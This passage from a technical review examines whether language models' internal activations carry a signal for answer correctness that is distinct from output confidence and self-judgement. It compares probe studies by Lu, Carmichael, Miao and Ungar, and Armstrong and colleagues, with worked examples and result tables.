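The third step is weak because a cue can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Suppose a model has learned that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, but its stronger association between Australia and Sydney determines its answer. As in the earlier example, it assigns Sydney a probability of 0.97, but its activations may contain a trace of Canberra. A probe could use that trace to flag an error that output entropy can't reveal.

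The most informative tests of whether correctness signals contain more than confidence use cases where the truth and the model's confidence disagree. The answer may depend on whether "confidence" means output entropy, self-judgement or spoken confidence. Patel and colleagues hold output entropy roughly fixed in their incorrectness comparison but don't measure the other two.

### When self-judgement and correctness conflict

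Lu tested how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given film character, with eight sampled answers per question. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random and asked the model whether each was correct. A pair was kept only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, which precedes the request to judge it.

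This gives four groups, because an answer can be right or wrong and the model can endorse or reject it. If m is the mean activation of a group, Lu defines three directions:

mixed = m(right, endorsed) − m(wrong, rejected)

self-judgement = ½[m(right, endorsed) − m(right, rejected)] + ½[m(wrong, endorsed) − m(wrong, rejected)]

correctness = ½[m(right, endorsed) − m(wrong, endorsed)] + ½[m(right, rejected) − m(wrong, rejected)]

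The mixed direction compares the two groups in which the verdict matches the truth and equals the sum of the other two directions. An answer's score on a direction is the dot product of its activation with that direction.

For example, suppose endorsement adds 4 to the first entry of an activation and correctness adds 1 to the second. The self-judgement direction is then (4, 0), the correctness direction is (0, 1) and the mixed direction is (4, 1).

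| Group | Mean activation | Score on the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | (4, 1) | 17 |
| Wrong but endorsed | (4, 0) | 16 |
| Right but rejected | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Wrong and rejected | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mixed direction ranks wrong answers that the model endorses above right answers that it rejects, whereas a direction that followed correctness would rank them the other way around. On answers where the model's verdict agrees with the truth, the mixed direction looks like an excellent correctness probe, but endorsement accounts for 16 of the 17 points.

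The models behaved similarly. Lu also calculated a direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. In all eight tests on the other subject, this direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs for that ranking of 0.567 to 0.874.

Separating the two directions did not solve this. The table shows AUROCs on the conflicting answers, averaged over the middle-to-late layers, for directions calculated on one subject and tested on the other.

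| Model | Self-judgement, mathematics to films | Correctness, mathematics to films | Self-judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement directions transferred in every case, while the correctness directions always scored below chance. The model rejects every right answer in this set and endorses every wrong one, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness has an AUROC of 0.778 for self-judgement.

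Lu found the same pattern when applying the directions to MMLU and to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, inserting each answer letter in turn as the model's reply. AUROCs were 0.544 to 0.823 for self-judgement and 0.206 to 0.487 for correctness. For Llama on MMLU, though, the comparison depends on only 13 correct answers that the model rejected.

### What the conflict test leaves open

A correctness direction can score below chance on the conflict test and still contain information about correctness. In the toy example, suppose correctness adds (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), so that its effect overlaps with that of endorsement. The correctness direction then becomes (1, 1). A right-but-rejected answer scores 2 and a wrong-but-endorsed one scores 4, so the direction fails the conflict test. But right answers still score higher than wrong ones among both endorsed answers (6 against 4) and rejected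 answers (2 against 0).

Lu's regression on all four groups, which compared answers to the same question, is consistent with this. In all eight tests, right answers still scored higher on the correctness direction after transfer to another subject than wrong answers with the same verdict. The model's verdict affected the score two to four times as much as correctness did. But in six of the eight tests, correctness affected scores on the self-judgement direction more than scores on the correctness direction. The correctness direction therefore captured little that was specific to correctness outside the subject on which Lu had calculated it.

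Llama's mathematics answers are an exception. On held-out mathematics questions, its correctness direction ranked the conflicting answers by correctness with an AUROC of 0.693, slightly better than the self-judgement direction ranked them by self-judgement (0.652). In the other seven combinations of model and subject, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 even on its own subject. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain a signal that can differ from its verdicts on mathematics, but the signal did not carry over to films.

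The sample is also highly selected. Of 5,549 mathematics questions, Llama gave both right and wrong usable answers to 3,394, and 1,539 of those passed the filter for confident verdicts. The first step removes every question that a model gets wrong all eight times, and errors like Sydney are most likely to be among those questions. Output entropy was probably high on many of the remaining questions, since the model's answers varied, so the results may not hold for confident errors as Patel and colleagues define them.

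Self-judgement also differs from output confidence. Among the film answers, correct answers that the model rejected tended to have more probable tokens than wrong answers it endorsed, in all four models. In mathematics, token probability tended to match the model's judgement instead. When Lu controlled for token probability and answer length, the self-judgement directions still transferred better than the correctness directions in all eight tests.

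Even among answers with similarly low entropy, the model might reject more of the wrong ones if asked to judge them. A pure incorrectness feature, which is more active on confident errors, could be tracking that tendency. One test would be to ask the model to judge each of its MMLU answers, then repeat the incorrectness comparison among answers with the same verdict.

### Controlling for output confidence

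Another way to look for a separate error signal is to remove whatever output confidence can explain and see what is left. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) did this for 14 models from six families. Its probes predicted a target derived from per-token loss (the log loss on each next token) on Wikipedia text, not whether answers were correct.

The main statistic is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. If x is the probe's score, y is the loss and z is the model's lack of confidence,

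r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with loss and 0.6 with lack of confidence, and loss has a correlation of 0.7 with lack of confidence. Confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between score and loss. The partial correlation between score and loss, controlling for confidence, is 0.08 / 0.57, or 0.14, so a probe that looked fairly good adds little information about loss beyond what confidence provides.

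Carmichael calculated this on ranks and controlled for the top token's probability and the length of the activation vector. On average, the controls reduced the correlation by 60.3%, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. For three models, Carmichael also added output entropy as a control:

| Model | No controls | Top probability and activation length | Entropy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
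| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

Controls that included entropy reduced Qwen's correlation by 84%. Controlling for top probability alone therefore understates how much of a probe's signal is available in the output.

The remainder varied widely between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. The two models have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same activation length, so those properties can't explain the difference. Training seems to matter, since the remainder in Pythia 1.4B fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even though the model's predictions improved greatly.

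The low remainder doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models Patel and colleagues studied, lacks information about wrong answers. Per-token loss depends on confidence more directly than answer correctness does. In a calibrated model, the expected loss on the next token equals the entropy of the model's prediction, and any other variation in loss is due to chance. A probe for loss should therefore measure mostly confidence.

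Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering without retraining them. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors that output confidence had missed, when each flagged 20% of answers. This is not clearly better than chance. Carmichael calculated that random flags would catch 13.0% on ordinary text with GPT-2, but there is no equivalent baseline for the question-answering tasks. Among confident answers to TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of 0.499 to 0.568 for detecting the wrong ones.

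The classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on Qwen2-7B's activations did much better on TruthfulQA than the model's own verdicts, which were no better than chance. This is good evidence that activations can contain information that the model's self-judgement does not use. It is weaker evidence of a general truth signal, because the classifier was trained on the same dataset and could have relied on how its true and false answers are worded.

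SAE features may also miss part of the remaining signal. In GPT-2, a probe on 24,576 SAE features had a partial correlation of 0.255 with loss, compared with 0.288 for a probe on the raw activation. Carmichael attributes the gap to SAE training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and so favours directions in which activations vary a lot, whereas the raw-activation probe used a direction in which they vary little. A search limited to SAE features, like the one by Patel and colleagues, could therefore underestimate how well a model's activations predict its errors.

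### Accuracy and spoken confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) make the clearest claim that a model has separate signals for its accuracy and its stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they trained two linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B. The first predicted the share of 50 attempts that the model would get right, using activations from prompts that asked only for an answer. The second predicted the model's confidence rating from 0 to 100, using activations from prompts that asked the model to give the rating without solving the problem. On held-out questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

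The two probes had almost perpendicular weight vectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 or −0.02.

Perpendicular probes can still measure the same thing. In the earlier example with activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), a probe that reads the first entry and one that reads the second have a cosine of 0 but always give the same score. To check for this, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted spoken confidence, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance, depending on the layer. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. The signals are therefore mostly separate, with some overlap.

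The relation between the two directions also depends on the prompt and the method, so a single cosine such as 0.04 is not a fixed property of the model. When Miao and Ungar calculated each direction as a difference between average activations, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if it had to rate its confidence and then solve the problem.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they added the confidence direction at the strength needed to bring the stated number close to the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 and Mistral 7B's from 0.351 to 0.033. Some of the improvement may come from recalibration, because they adjusted the probe's predictions using separate questions but didn't do the same for the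 original stated confidence.

Spoken confidence can change while the answer probabilities stay the same, so none of this shows that accuracy is separate from output entropy. If a model's spoken confidence were always 90, it would be uninformative, but the model's output entropy could still predict its errors well. To test the relationship that Patel and colleagues study, a researcher would have to train one probe for output entropy and another for correctness on the same activations, then compare their scores.

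### Question difficulty

The accuracy probe used by Miao and Ungar reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so it can only estimate how hard the question is for that model, not whether a particular answer is right. The same is true of the probe that predicted, before the model had written any code, whether a program would pass its tests.

Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Then 75% of its right answers are to easy questions, compared with 12.5% of its wrong ones. A score that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of

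0.75 × 0.875 + ½(0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 0.81

The first term covers pairs in which the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one. The second gives half credit for ties. The result is slightly above the 0.787 that Patel and colleagues report for three confounded features. Yet the score could do no better than chance at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

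A signal that tracks difficulty can work well in a system that withholds doubtful answers. But its AUROC is weak evidence of whether the model represents that a specific answer is wrong, and difficulty is probably closely related to uncertainty.

When Lu calculated the directions only from differences between answers to the same question, self-judgement directions still transferred better than correctness directions in all eight tests. Question difficulty therefore can't explain why they transferred better.

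Patel and colleagues have only one answer per question, but they could get more by reordering the options. The model would probably then answer some questions confidently in both cases, but correctly in one order and incorrectly in another. A feature that was more active on the wrong answers to those questions would be a much better candidate for an error signal than one found by comparing different questions.

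### Correctness directions across tasks

If a model has a general signal for truth, a correctness direction found on one task should work on others. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences. To answer a new question, they chose the option that scored highest on the resulting direction.

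The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new title suggests that the researchers have moved away from their original conclusion that activations contain much more information about correctness than a model's outputs use. The results below come from the original version and address the narrower question of whether the directions are the same across tasks.

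In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines of 0.10 or less. The highest cosine across all five models was 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

Sampling noise probably explains part of why the cosines are so low. Given the reported variation in the differences from question to question, two directions calculated from separate sets of 50 ARC questions in Llama-3.1-8B would have an expected cosine of at most about 0.35. Values of 0.10 or less are still well below that, but they are less striking than they would be if the maximum were 1.

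The transfer results are more informative. The table shows how many percentage points an ARC direction raised or lowered accuracy on other tasks, compared with choosing the option with the highest average token log-probability.

| Tested on | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
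| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The ARC directions mostly helped on other exam questions but hurt performance on HellaSwag. Directions calculated from TruthfulQA's own questions gained 38.1 to 44.9 points on that benchmark, far more than the ARC directions did. The cosine similarity between two directions is a poor predictor of transfer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points.

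The ARC direction also failed on answers a model wrote itself. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for the best possible choices. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short exam options and free-form replies. The result is a reason for caution about correctness directions derived from answers the model didn't write.

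Correctness directions also transferred poorly in the studies by Cho and colleagues and by Lu, whereas self-judgement directions transferred well. We would expect this from the argument from internal cues. A model may assess its own answers in much the same way on any subject, but the cues that indicate an arithmetic error may have little in common with those that indicate it has named the wrong actor.

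Successful transfer is weak evidence that a signal follows correctness, because we would expect a confidence signal to transfer too. This applies to the confounded features that Patel and colleagues found on MMLU, which also predicted errors and changed accuracy on ARC-Challenge.

An adapted conflict test could use output entropy in place of self-judgement. The conflicting answers would then be the uncertain-correct and confident-incorrect ones. Output entropy ranks every confident error as more likely to be correct than every uncertain-correct answer, so its AUROC on this comparison is exactly 0. If the classifier based on three features at layer 18 also scored well below 0.5, it would be following confidence more than correctness. A score above 0.5 would mean that the classifier contains information about errors that outweighs the model's confidence.
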